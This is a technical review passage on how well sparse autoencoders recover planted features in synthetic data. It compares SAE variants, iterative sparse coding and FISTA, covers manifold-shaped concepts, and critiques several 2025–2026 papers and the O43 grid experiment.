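The main dataset had 16 features in 8 dimensions. Each sample had exactly three active features, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, plus some Gaussian noise. Half of the nonzero coefficients were therefore negative. O'Neill and colleagues scored the codes with their correlation version of MCC.

This score doesn't fit the proof's treatment of signs. A latent equal to the absolute value of its coefficient would satisfy the proof but have zero correlation with the coefficient, because positive and negative values would cancel out. A latent that matched the coefficient when it was positive and was zero otherwise would score about 0.73. If the latents used ReLU, as in the proof, scores near 0.7 may be close to the best that sparse codes could achieve.

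The team varied what each method was given. In one condition, they trained encoders directly on the true codes. In another, they fixed the dictionary at the true one, and in the third they provided neither the true codes nor the true dictionary. They then repeated the tests with Zipf-distributed features, whose probability of being active and strength were both proportional to 1/rank.

| Given to the method | Best at recovering codes | Approximate MCC, equal frequencies | Approximate MCC, Zipf |
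|---|---|---|---|
| True codes | Hidden-layer encoder, by about 0.1 over the SAE | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True dictionary | Inference-time optimisation, then the hidden-layer encoder | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither | Iterative sparse coding, by over 10% | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of a weak encoder, since the SAE did worse even when trained on the right answers. The gap was slightly larger in a test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. The second row is harder to interpret because, in the losses O'Neill and colleagues give, inference-time optimisation had an L1 penalty, while the SAE and the hidden-layer encoder minimised only reconstruction error. With 16 directions in 8 dimensions, many codes reconstruct a sample exactly, so the penalty may explain some of inference-time optimisation's advantage.

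When the methods had to learn everything, the hidden layer improved the codes only slightly, but both the hidden-layer encoder and iterative sparse coding scored about 10% higher than the SAE on the dictionary. Random directions already score about 0.6 at this size, so a 10% difference is larger than it looks.

Zipf frequencies raised the scores when either the codes or the dictionary was known and lowered them when neither was. This suggests that inferring the codes became easier, while learning the directions of rare, weak features became harder. Iterative sparse coding still did best, but by a smaller margin.

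It also did better than the SAE at nearly all the other combinations the team tried of the numbers of features, dimensions and active features, especially where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. However, its codes weren't strictly sparse. Every latent was slightly active on every sample, so the team had to apply thresholds to get a meaningful L0. A standard dictionary-learning program using least-angle regression, an established way to solve the L1 problem, did better still, so iterative methods can probably do better than the team's own version did. The SAEs were also basic, and O'Neill and colleagues list TopK and JumpReLU as future work.

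They report that iterative sparse coding used about as much compute as the encoder with 256 hidden units. This comparison is doubtful because their published formulas for training count some of the operations in sparse coding for every sample, but count the other methods' operations for only one sample per pass through the data.

### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dictionary or the encoder limits an SAE more. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, they kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, a faster version of the update above. If the encoder were the main problem, the codes should have improved a lot.

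They planted random directions, with coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. During training, the first feature occurred only with features from one half of the list, and during testing only with features from the other half. An encoder that had relied on which features usually occurred together would make mistakes in testing.

With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly. With most SAEs' dictionaries, it did hardly better than the SAEs' own encoders, with code scores between about 0.15 and 0.4. A version that learned its own dictionary, alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates, scored 0.75 to 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the SAEs' dictionaries were the bottleneck.

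The evidence about ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs is weaker than it looks, because about 90% of their latents were active on a typical sample, while only 10% of the features were. The 2022 experiment showed that an SAE with too weak a penalty can reconstruct well from poor directions, so a stronger penalty might have given these SAEs better dictionaries.

In the smaller tests, TopK with the right number of active latents gave the opposite result, a good dictionary and a bad encoder. With 100 features, 10 of them active, its dictionary directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the features. But only 49% of the latents it activated were the right ones, and its code score levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 however much training data it had. FISTA with the same dictionary scored about 0.87, even on the combinations missing from training.

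With 5,000 features, every method failed to learn the directions, including the one based on FISTA. The learned directions had cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the features, and just 3% of the latents that TopK activated were correct. The training set had 5,000 samples with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared only about ten times. The four-feature absorption test, by comparison, used 100 million samples. The failure with 5,000 features may therefore be due more to a lack of data than to SAEs themselves.

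Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimated that FISTA, given the true dictionary, needs roughly 2k ln(N/k) dimensions for recovery, a compressed-sensing ratio of about 0.5. By that rule, the main dataset of O'Neill and colleagues would need about 10 dimensions, but it had 8. Some of the errors on that dataset may come from having too few dimensions rather than from the methods.

### Whether a network could use such codes

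Bricken and colleagues had worried that a stronger encoder might find features that the language model itself can't use. Like an SAE encoder, a layer of the model applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity to its activations. If detecting a feature takes 100 rounds of correction, the next layer probably can't use it.

O'Neill and colleagues call this objection overly conservative, because many rounds of attention and MLP computation produce the activations. Those rounds let a model build complicated representations, but its next layer may still be unable to decode them in one step. The objection is weaker against an encoder with one hidden layer, since an MLP layer in the model has a similar structure.

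Decoding methods that use more computation could need far fewer dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and about 20,000 with a linear readout that has a small error. Both figures leave out unknown constants, but a typical model with 4,096 dimensions falls between them. They take this as a reason to use nonlinear methods. It could equally mean that a model whose layers rely on linear readouts keeps fewer features active, or places the important ones where they are easy to read. Planted data can't show which explanation is right, because no later layer has to use the planted features.

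The objection also applies more to codes than to directions. A researcher could use a compute-intensive method to learn the dictionary and then train an encoder for it that uses little compute. The main obstacle would be scale, since *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which sparse-coding algorithms could handle tens of millions of codes.

Better inference also won't fix a training objective that favours the wrong dictionary. Dorrell's result on parent and child features holds for any encoder, so the objective would favour absorption even with exact L1 inference. In *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit reconstructed samples well partly by fitting the interference between features. O'Neill and colleagues planted no correlations between features, so their results don't show how iterative sparse coding would handle a hierarchy.

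### Tests on language models

O'Neill and colleagues trained a standard SAE and one whose encoder had a hidden layer on GPT-2 Small activations from 406 million tokens. Both had 16,896 latents, with about 40 active at a time. The hidden layer reduced the reconstruction error from 6.2% to 5.1% of the error from always guessing the mean. It also reduced the share of dead latents from 71% to 66%. That left about 17% more working latents, which could account for part of the improvement.

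To test interpretability, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 200 random latents from examples that activated them. A second copy of GPT-4 then used each description to predict which of ten new examples would activate the latent. The two encoders scored similarly. In the abstract of their 2025 conference version, they say that more expressive encoders achieve greater interpretability, but this GPT-2 comparison supports only the weaker claim in an earlier abstract that interpretability was similar. The comparison suggests that a hidden layer can improve reconstruction without making latents harder to describe. It doesn't show that the codes are more accurate or that GPT-2 uses them, and it didn't include iterative sparse coding, the method that had done best on planted data.

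Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested iterative coding on language models by training classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, the classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with the iterative method, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the iterative method beat both alternatives by less than 0.2 percentage points. These classifiers can combine many latents, so a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence that any single latent matches a feature of the model.

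## Planted concepts that are not single directions

In all the generators so far, each feature has a fixed direction, and its coefficient changes only its strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Altering these circles inside Mistral 7B changed its answers to sums about days and months.

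Some researchers have therefore planted clusters, circles and surfaces instead of lines. Below, "concept" means a planted object of any shape, while "feature" still means a single direction.

### Where a latent can fire

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE's activation function limits which concepts the SAE can detect. A latent stands for one concept only if it fires on that concept's samples and no others, so the region where it fires has to fit the concept's shape.

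A ReLU latent with encoder direction w and bias b fires on an input x when w · x + b is above zero, so it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. With either function, a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

A TopK latent fires when its score is among the k highest. Doubling a sample doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the region where a latent fires is made of cones with their tips at the origin (or at the bias, if the SAE subtracts one first). TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle but not by distance from the tip. It also uses the same number of latents for a simple concept as for a complicated one.

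### Clusters inside a triangle

To test the first of these limits, Hindupur and colleagues planted six round clusters in a plane. The centres were 60 degrees apart and alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin, and each sample belonged to exactly one cluster. The SAEs had 128 latents.

The three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 units from the origin, so the inner clusters lie inside it. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. A ReLU latent can therefore reach an F1 of at most about 0.67 on an inner cluster, by firing on that cluster and one outer cluster.

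ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster and never more than 0.5 on an inner one. A latent that fires on three of the six clusters would score exactly 0.5.

TopK scored rather poorly on both kinds, even though all six clusters lie at different angles, which should have helped it. This may be because the smallest k was 4. Two latents are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, so the limit did little to push the SAE toward learning a latent for each cluster. The researchers report that TopK used just two latents as axes for all the data. This gave it the lowest reconstruction error of the SAEs they tested, another case where an SAE reconstructs data well with directions that don't match what was planted.

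### Clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions

The second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had the same total variance but varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The SAEs had 512 latents. The TopK SAEs' error on a cluster fell below 20% of that cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For example, k = 8 was enough for the 6-dimensional cluster but not for the others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all of them.

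This test measures how many latents an SAE uses but can't show whether their directions are correct, because each cluster spreads equally in all of its dimensions and no direction within it is more correct than another. The comparison also leaves out BatchTopK, which can use more latents on some samples than on others and might avoid the problem.

### An SAE that measures distance

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both datasets. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in the space of activations, and the encoder compares the sample's distance to every prototype:

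z = sparsemax(−s‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Sparsemax returns the list of nonnegative activations that add up to 1 and is closest to its input. The SAE learns the scale s, which controls how many latents are active. Suppose two prototypes lie at 0 and 1 on a line. A sample at 0.25 activates them at 0.75 and 0.25 when s = 1, but activates only the nearer one when s = 4. During training, a penalty on the distance between a sample and its active prototypes pulls the prototypes towards the data.

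A SpaDE latent fires only near its prototype, so it can isolate an inner cluster. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 on both inner and outer clusters, although SpaDE sometimes split a cluster in two. With one setting, the number of active latents almost exactly matched each cluster's dimension on the second dataset.

These datasets suit SpaDE well, because its designers chose distances and a flexible number of latents to handle the same two properties. Each sample also contains only one concept, a restriction the researchers acknowledge. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that prototypes can't separate concepts that add together. Their proof concerns manifolds (curves and surfaces such as circles and spheres) that lie in orthogonal subspaces. If every sample is a point from one manifold plus a point from another, a prototype close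 to the data must include a contribution from both, so it can't lie close to either manifold alone.

This also increases the number of prototypes needed. If ten points are enough to cover each of two circles, covering every combination takes 100 prototypes, whereas an SAE that adds directions could use 20 latents. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance in activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, while the ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained explained at least 84%.

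### Why an SAE keeps adding latents to a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. As in the three-arrow example, four latents pointing right, left, up and down are enough to reconstruct every point. But adding more latents kept lowering the loss slightly, with each latent firing on a shorter arc, a pattern they call tiling.

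Tiling lowers the L1 penalty in the same way as composed latents do, because one latent pointing straight at a sample needs less total activation than two on either side of it. If n latents are evenly spaced and each point uses its two nearest neighbours, the average total activation is

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24.

As with composed latents, a small reduction in loss on a common concept can outweigh a large reduction on a rare one. At λ = 0.1, with exact reconstruction, tiling the circle with 8 latents instead of 4 lowers the loss by about 0.0055 per added latent on each sample that contains the circle. Using a latent for a new feature with a coefficient of 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 on each sample that contains the feature. Adding latents to the circle therefore lowers the average loss more if the circle is more than about 165 times as common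 as the feature. For going from 8 latents to 24, the circle must be more than about 2,900 times as common.

### When tiling crowds out rare features

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of how neural networks allocate capacity to predict when this becomes serious. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. With a large α, frequency falls quickly with rank, and with a small β, extra latents keep reducing the loss on the manifold even when it already has many.

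The simplest case has one manifold and many ordinary features. After the SAE has found D features, the gain from finding the next one is proportional to D^−(1+α). The gain from another latent on the manifold is proportional to n^−(1+β). The best allocation makes these gains equal, so n grows in proportion to

D^((1+α)/(1+β))

If β is less than α, the exponent is above 1, and nearly all new latents eventually go to the manifold. In a simulation with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

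A circle alone shouldn't cause this, because by the formula above, the amount by which tiling can still reduce the activation falls as 1/n², which corresponds to a β of 2. Spheres in more dimensions take many more latents to cover. For spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. That figure is probably too low for this purpose, because they fitted it to the whole loss, which includes a penalty of about λ that adding latents can't remove.

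When they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this the best reason to think that manifolds may not be a problem in practice, because the circles in language models also vary in radius.

The flat boundaries of ReLU and JumpReLU, the two activation functions tested, may explain why tiling stopped. A latent with a threshold of 0.45 fires within 26 degrees of its direction at a radius of 0.5 but within 77 degrees at a radius of 2, so it can't pick out the same narrow arc at every radius. The result may not hold for TopK, because the region where a TopK latent fires is made of cones and can cover the same arc at every radius.

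Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs on language models waste latents in this way. They estimated α from how often latents fire in two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. On a logarithmic plot, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1+α), so α would be negative, which would mean tiling is harmless.

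They also looked for tiling directly, since latents packed around a manifold should have very close neighbours. Few latents in the Gemma SAEs had such neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, that neighbour was always dead.

### Scoring without planted directions

MMCS and MCC compare latents with a list of planted directions, but a planted circle has no unique list because every direction in its plane is equally valid. If an experimenter used two axes of the plane as the true dictionary, latents rotated by 45 degrees would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with them, even though they described the circle equally well. For the same reason, two SAEs trained from different seeds could learn different directions without either being wrong.

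Bhalla and colleagues therefore score whether a small group of latents can rebuild a manifold's contribution to each sample. They planted 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each test sample was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and scored each manifold as follows:

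1. Take the samples that contain the manifold, and encode them with the SAE.
2. Choose the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variance in the manifold's true contribution, remove that direction, and repeat until there are n latents.
3. Set all other activations to zero and decode.
4. Compute the share of the variance in the true contribution that the result explains.

A score near 1 means that the group captures the manifold. The main test sets n to the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle. This may be too strict, because two latents whose activations can't be negative can't reach every side of a circle centred on the origin. The selection step also gains nothing by adding "left" after "right", because the two directions explain the same variance. An SAE with perfect latents for right, left, up and down could therefore score only 0.5 when n is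 two.

Scores were highest when k was about 4. At lower k, unrelated groups of latents covered different parts of a manifold. At higher k, many redundant latents fired on each point, and no small group accounted for the whole manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Recovery can't be complete even at this peak, because four manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average, too many for four active latents. All 48 manifolds together need only 126 dimensions, counting one for a line segment, so they would fit into the 128 available without superposition.

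Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by when they fire. They used an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. On the planted data, the resulting groups matched the manifolds, most clearly at a k of about 8 to 16. Engels and colleagues had instead grouped latents by the cosine between their decoder directions. That can fail because latents on opposite sides of a circle have a cosine of −1, and those a quarter turn apart have a cosine of 0.

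On Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructing concepts such as dates and colours took many more latents than the concepts have dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues interpret this as dilution.

### The case for testing single directions first

A line is the simplest manifold, and an SAE that fails on lines is unlikely to do better on circles. This is a reason to keep using generators such as SynthSAEBench, whose features are single directions. Tests with lines also have a definite right answer. Peng and colleagues proved a broader version of the uniqueness theorem described earlier. If samples are exact sums of at most K features, then under similar conditions no other dictionary can describe them exactly with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features.

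The theorem doesn't cover circles because it requires every combination of K features to occur, and a point on a circle can't be both left and right of the centre. Rotating the four latents for right, left, up and down by any angle gives another dictionary of the same size that describes the circle exactly, with at most two latents active at any point.

Peng and colleagues treat single directions as a hypothesis to test, and their evidence for it is that some directions reappeared in SAEs of different sizes. When Bhalla and colleagues compared several types of SAE on Llama, however, the decoder directions matched poorly, although the SAEs' activations on samples from a known manifold were organised in much the same way. Both results could be right, because a language model may contain stable single directions as well as circles. Tiled manifolds could account for some of the directions that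 Peng and colleagues did not recover in every larger SAE.

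## 3,200 features in 100 dimensions with unequal frequencies

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and TopK recovered nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the test with unequal frequencies drawn from a log-uniform distribution. This distribution spreads the frequencies evenly over powers of ten, so a few features are common and most are rare.

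Both datasets had 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active features per sample, and every SAE had the true number of latents and the true average L0. The table gives the share of features that some latent matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features | 7–9% |
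| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 1 feature | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that failed explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four explained about 71%, although TopK recovered five or six times as many features as the others. Comparing the four by reconstruction would have given no reason to prefer TopK.

### What the recovered features cover

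These percentages count rare and common features equally. The SAEs recovered mostly the most frequent features, so their dictionaries cover more of the data than the percentages suggest. For example, if the frequencies span a factor of 10,000 and 20 features are active on average, the most common feature occurs in about 5.8% of samples and the rarest in about one in 174,000. The most common 9% of features then account for 56% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for 98%. On such data, TopK could have a correct latent for nearly every feature active in a typical sample and still miss more than half of all the features. The 56% and 98% shares would both be smaller if the range of frequencies were narrower.

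Unequal frequencies are more realistic, and they helped the three SAEs that had failed. With equal frequencies and random directions, the data vary by roughly the same amount in every direction, so no feature stands out early in training. A common feature adds variance along its own direction, which probably makes it easier to find. These results from Korznikov and colleagues show that a more realistic dataset isn't always a harder one, though they may be right that adding realistic correlations is unlikely to improve SAEs that already fail on independent features.

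The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more mid-frequency features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but missed some of the most common ones. Its nested groups held 50%, 30% and 20% of the latents. These data have no hierarchy that nesting could help capture.

### From all SAEs to three out of four

The original abstract, from February 2026, was about SAEs in general. It reported that they recover only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance, and concluded that they "fail at their core task". The main text covered BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and the TopK result was in an appendix. The revised abstract, which Korznikov and colleagues published on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, says that three of four types of SAE recover 7–9%. It concludes that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, and that current metrics can't be used to certify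 that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The revised claim is much better supported. TopK is a standard type of SAE, and it succeeded when frequencies were equal, so it isn't true that SAEs in general can't recover features from such data. Even "three out of four" overstates how many separate designs failed, because the team built its Matryoshka SAE on BatchTopK.

Korznikov and colleagues used the partly frozen SAEs described earlier to connect the planted data to language models. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on causal editing, interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). Frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive with trained ones, which the team took as a sign that TopK's success on planted data was an artifact of the simplified setting.

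That inference is weak. If SAEs with random directions can do well on these tests, the tests can't show whether a trained TopK SAE has the right directions. Failures on synthetic data count for more than successes only if the data are easier than real activations. These data may be harder in one important way, because they have 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues later ran the same four types on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and partly hierarchical, and TopK again did best. With k set to 100, it had an MMCS of 0.825, compared with 0.375 to 0.499 for the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on the same benchmark, but the two comparisons probably used different widths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents, and an SAE of that width couldn't average 0.825 over 16,384 features, so Korznikov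 and colleagues must have used wider SAEs or averaged over latents instead.

### How crowded the data are

The equal-frequency data have a compressed-sensing ratio of about 1.01, eleven times that of the 2022 experiment. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimated a limit of about 0.5 for reliable codes, so by their estimate these data would need about 200 dimensions instead of 100.

The features are so crowded that a simple encoder would mostly identify the wrong ones, even with the correct dictionary. Suppose that each latent's encoder direction equals its feature and that all 20 active features have a coefficient of 1. The latent for an active feature should receive an input of 1, but overlap with the other active features adds an error with a typical size of √20/10, or about 0.45. There are more than 3,000 inactive features, and many of their latents receive an input above 1 by chance. Only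 about seven of the 20 latents with the highest inputs would correspond to active features. In the 2022 data, with five active features in 256 dimensions, the five latents with the highest inputs would nearly always be the right ones.

A trained encoder can do better than this, but the SAE's codes are still likely to contain many errors. TopK's result shows that training can find the directions anyway. Each feature appears in many samples with different sets of other features, so their interference tends to average out of its learned direction, but not out of the code for any one sample.

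Crowding also makes good reconstruction easy. An untrained dictionary of 3,200 random latents can be divided into 20 groups of 160. For each sample, the encoder chooses the latent in the first group that points closest to the sample, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with the next group on the remainder. The best of 160 random directions in 100 dimensions removes about 7% of the remaining squared length, so after 20 rounds about 0.93²⁰, or 23%, is left. This dictionary explains about 77% of the variance, more than the SAEs that failed. Its encoder is better than theirs because it chooses latents one at a time, but it needs no information about the planted features. An explained variance of 67% is therefore unimpressive on these data.

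The team chose 32 features per dimension to match their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. But those SAEs mostly used 160 active latents, or 7% of the number of dimensions, compared with 20% in the planted data. If 73,728 and 160 were the right numbers for Gemma, its ratio would be about 0.43, less than half that of the planted data. Nobody knows the right numbers, so the planted data aren't necessarily too crowded, but the difficulty also depends heavily on how many features are active at once, which the team didn't match.

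Unequal frequencies reduce the crowding a little. When all features are equally frequent, ln(N/k) is the logarithm of one divided by a feature's frequency. A natural way to extend this to unequal frequencies is to average that logarithm over all feature occurrences. In the example with frequencies spanning a factor of 10,000, this lowers the ratio from 1.01 to about 0.77.

### Why TopK succeeded

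The team's explanation, that TopK sets a hard limit on the number of active latents in each sample, fits the results, because BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the Matryoshka SAE all let that number vary between samples. The number of active features in these data also varies, so a flexible limit should suit the data better. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the flexible limit for this purpose and reports better reconstruction than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

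BatchTopK's flexibility could do harm when samples differ in norm. Doubling a sample roughly doubles its latents' activations, and BatchTopK keeps the largest activations in the whole batch. A sample with a few very strong features, which log-normal coefficients produce fairly often, can therefore take latents away from a sample with many weak ones. TopK gives every sample 20 latents regardless of its norm. Repeating the experiment with all coefficients equal to 1 would test this explanation.

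The effect must arise at least partly during training. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* describes an attempt to swap the two activation functions after training, applying BatchTopK to an SAE trained with TopK and vice versa. Neither swap worked, which suggests that training with the two functions produces different solutions, rather than similar dictionaries from which they just select different latents.

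A hard limit on active latents doesn't help an SAE recover the planted features if the limit is too high. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model that stored 22 features well in 8 dimensions. With k set to 4, the SAEs recovered all 22 features in every run, at a cosine threshold of 0.9. With k set to 13, their reconstruction error was more than 30 times lower, but they recovered only 11% of the features, about as many as 128 random directions would. Thirteen latents are more than enough to reach any point in 8 dimensions, so the limit no longer favored the planted directions. TopK may have recovered the 3,200 features so well partly because Korznikov and colleagues set k to the true average number of active features.

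BatchTopK recovered 50 correlated features exactly in *Sparse but Wrong*, at a ratio of about 0.17, so it does not always fail. The results on SynthSAEBench point to a problem with its training on harder data. Korznikov and colleagues found that, with k set to 20, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance and TopK 90%. BatchTopK also recovered the features less well, so its training probably failed to find a solution that would have been better even by its own objective. If it had recovered the features less well but reconstructed the data better, the objective would be the likely cause.

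The team's observations on Gemma suggest how training might get stuck. Early in a JumpReLU SAE's training, explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If something similar happens on planted data, training could remove most of the SAE's error by adjusting how it combines nearly random directions, leaving little error to drive improvement in the directions themselves.

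Changes to the training recipe can greatly improve feature recovery. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same number of planted features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 features per dimension. A standard BatchTopK run had an MCC of 0.53. A run from the same seed reached 0.81 with a rule for keeping latents active during the first 90% of training, a decaying learning rate and a retuned L0. The number of dead latents fell from 1,577 to 504. Even 1,577 is less than 10% of the dictionary, so reviving dead latents can't account for the whole improvement, and the other two changes probably contributed. The data differ from those of Korznikov and colleagues, and the modified run still missed some features, but the result weakens the case that BatchTopK's activation function alone causes poor recovery.

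### Rare features and the length of training

Rarity explains only some of the missing features. In the equal-frequency dataset, every feature occurred in one sample in 160, and TopK found nearly all of them, so BatchTopK's failure there wasn't due to too few examples of particular features. More training might still have helped BatchTopK escape a poor solution. TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% is much more likely to come from rarity, since the unequal frequencies were the main change.

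The paper trains its language-model SAEs on 500 million tokens each but doesn't give the training length for the synthetic runs, so it's hard to judge whether the rarest features occurred often enough for the SAEs to learn them. For their own benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 200 million samples in batches of 1,024. With that much data, every feature in the equal-frequency dataset would occur 1.25 million times. In the example above, the rarest feature would occur about 1,150 times, or once every 170 batches. With 10 million samples, it would occur fewer than 60 times.

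More samples might not be enough, because rare features also have little effect on the loss. At the same strength, missing the rarest feature in that example adds, on average, one ten-thousandth as much to the loss as missing the most common one. A latent that points near a rare feature receives a useful update only in the few batches that contain that feature. In the other batches, the latent can activate through interference and drift towards more common features. Crowded data make this worse by producing more interference.

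Separating the effects of rarity and crowding would require varying them one at a time. Peng and colleagues ran something close to half of this test, varying how steeply frequency fell with rank while keeping the ratio at about 0.10. They planted 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active per sample. They also varied the TopK SAEs' width from 128 to 4,096 latents, and measured how far recovery extended down the list of features ordered from most to least frequent. Running the same sweep at a ratio near 1 would show how much of TopK's loss comes from rare features and how much from crowding.

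Better training can recover some of the rare features from the same data. In the experiment with 16,384 features, the modified BatchTopK recipe raised the F1 score for rare features from 0.30 to 0.59, and the gains extended into the rarest fifth. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proposes a training method called BeFOND, which recovered more features in every fifth of the frequency range.

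## Varying nesting, penalty and dictionary size over a full grid

Most of the experiments so far vary one or two settings at a time, so they don't show at which settings SAEs switch from recovering features to merging them. Problem O43 in the MAIS agenda is to map where this happens. The experiment, specified in advance down to the learning rate, varies the share of features that come in parent–child pairs, the strength of the L1 penalty and the number of latents. Plascencia ran part of the experiment exactly as specified and all of it with a faster training method. None of the 3,500 SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a pair.

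Lionel Levine, who runs the agenda, says the AI models Claude and GPT generated over 100 pages of such problems while he was writing *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians. The survey poses the mathematical question behind O43: when does every dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty contain the true directions, and when does the best dictionary merge features that occur together?

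### The O43 protocol

The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, with random directions that stay the same throughout. The features are randomly paired into 128 candidate parent-child pairs, and the nesting fraction γ sets how many are nested. In each sample, each feature has an independent random draw that succeeds with probability 1/32. A child in a nested pair is present only when both its own draw and its parent's succeed, so it never occurs without its parent and is present in about one sample in 1,024. Every other feature is present whenever its own draw succeeds. Coefficients are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and there is no noise.

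With no nesting, eight features are active on average, which gives a compressed-sensing ratio of 0.43. This is nearly five times the ratio in the 2022 experiment but less than half the ratio for the data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

The SAE has a ReLU encoder, decoder columns of length one and no decoder bias. It minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The grid combines these settings:

- eleven nesting fractions from 0 to 1
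- five penalties λ (0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01)
- three dictionary sizes (128, 256 and 512 latents)

This makes 165 cells, or 3,300 fits with 20 seeds each. Every SAE trains on the same 262,144 samples for its nesting fraction. Training takes 200,000 updates, each of which uses all the samples. The protocol then scores the SAE on 65,536 new samples by these definitions:

- **Recovery:** every feature has a latent of its own with a cosine of at least 0.95.
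- **Merge:** a latent lies within a distance of 0.05 of some combination αfᵢ + βfₖ, where α and β are both at least 0.1, and its cosine with each of the two features is at most 0.9.
- **Split:** at least two latents have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same feature.

Latents that never activate on the new samples can't count towards a merge or a split.

The merge test is much stricter than the recovery test. To pass the merge test, a latent must lie within about 3 degrees of the plane containing the two features, whereas the recovery test's cosine threshold of 0.95 allows a latent to be 18 degrees from its feature. An SAE could therefore score no merges at all even if all its latents were slightly noisy versions of merged pairs.

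The merges that theory predicts for these data would also only narrowly pass the test. Because the coefficients vary, absorption should be only partial, as it was when the animal feature varied in strength. A rough calculation for two features at right angles suggests that the lowest-loss child latent at these penalties leans about 30 degrees towards the parent, compared with 45 degrees in the animal and dog example. Its cosine with the child is therefore about 0.87, just under the limit of 0.9. However, Plascencia checked that the test detects the merged optimum from the agenda's two-feature proof, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the absence of merges.

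### Near-perfect reconstruction with dense codes

Plascencia ran ten cells under the exact protocol, 200 fits in total. Nine of them had 256 latents and covered all five penalties at γ = 0.5 and five nesting fractions at λ = 0.01. The tenth had 512 latents. No fit produced a full recovery or a merge, and splits appeared only with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 fits.

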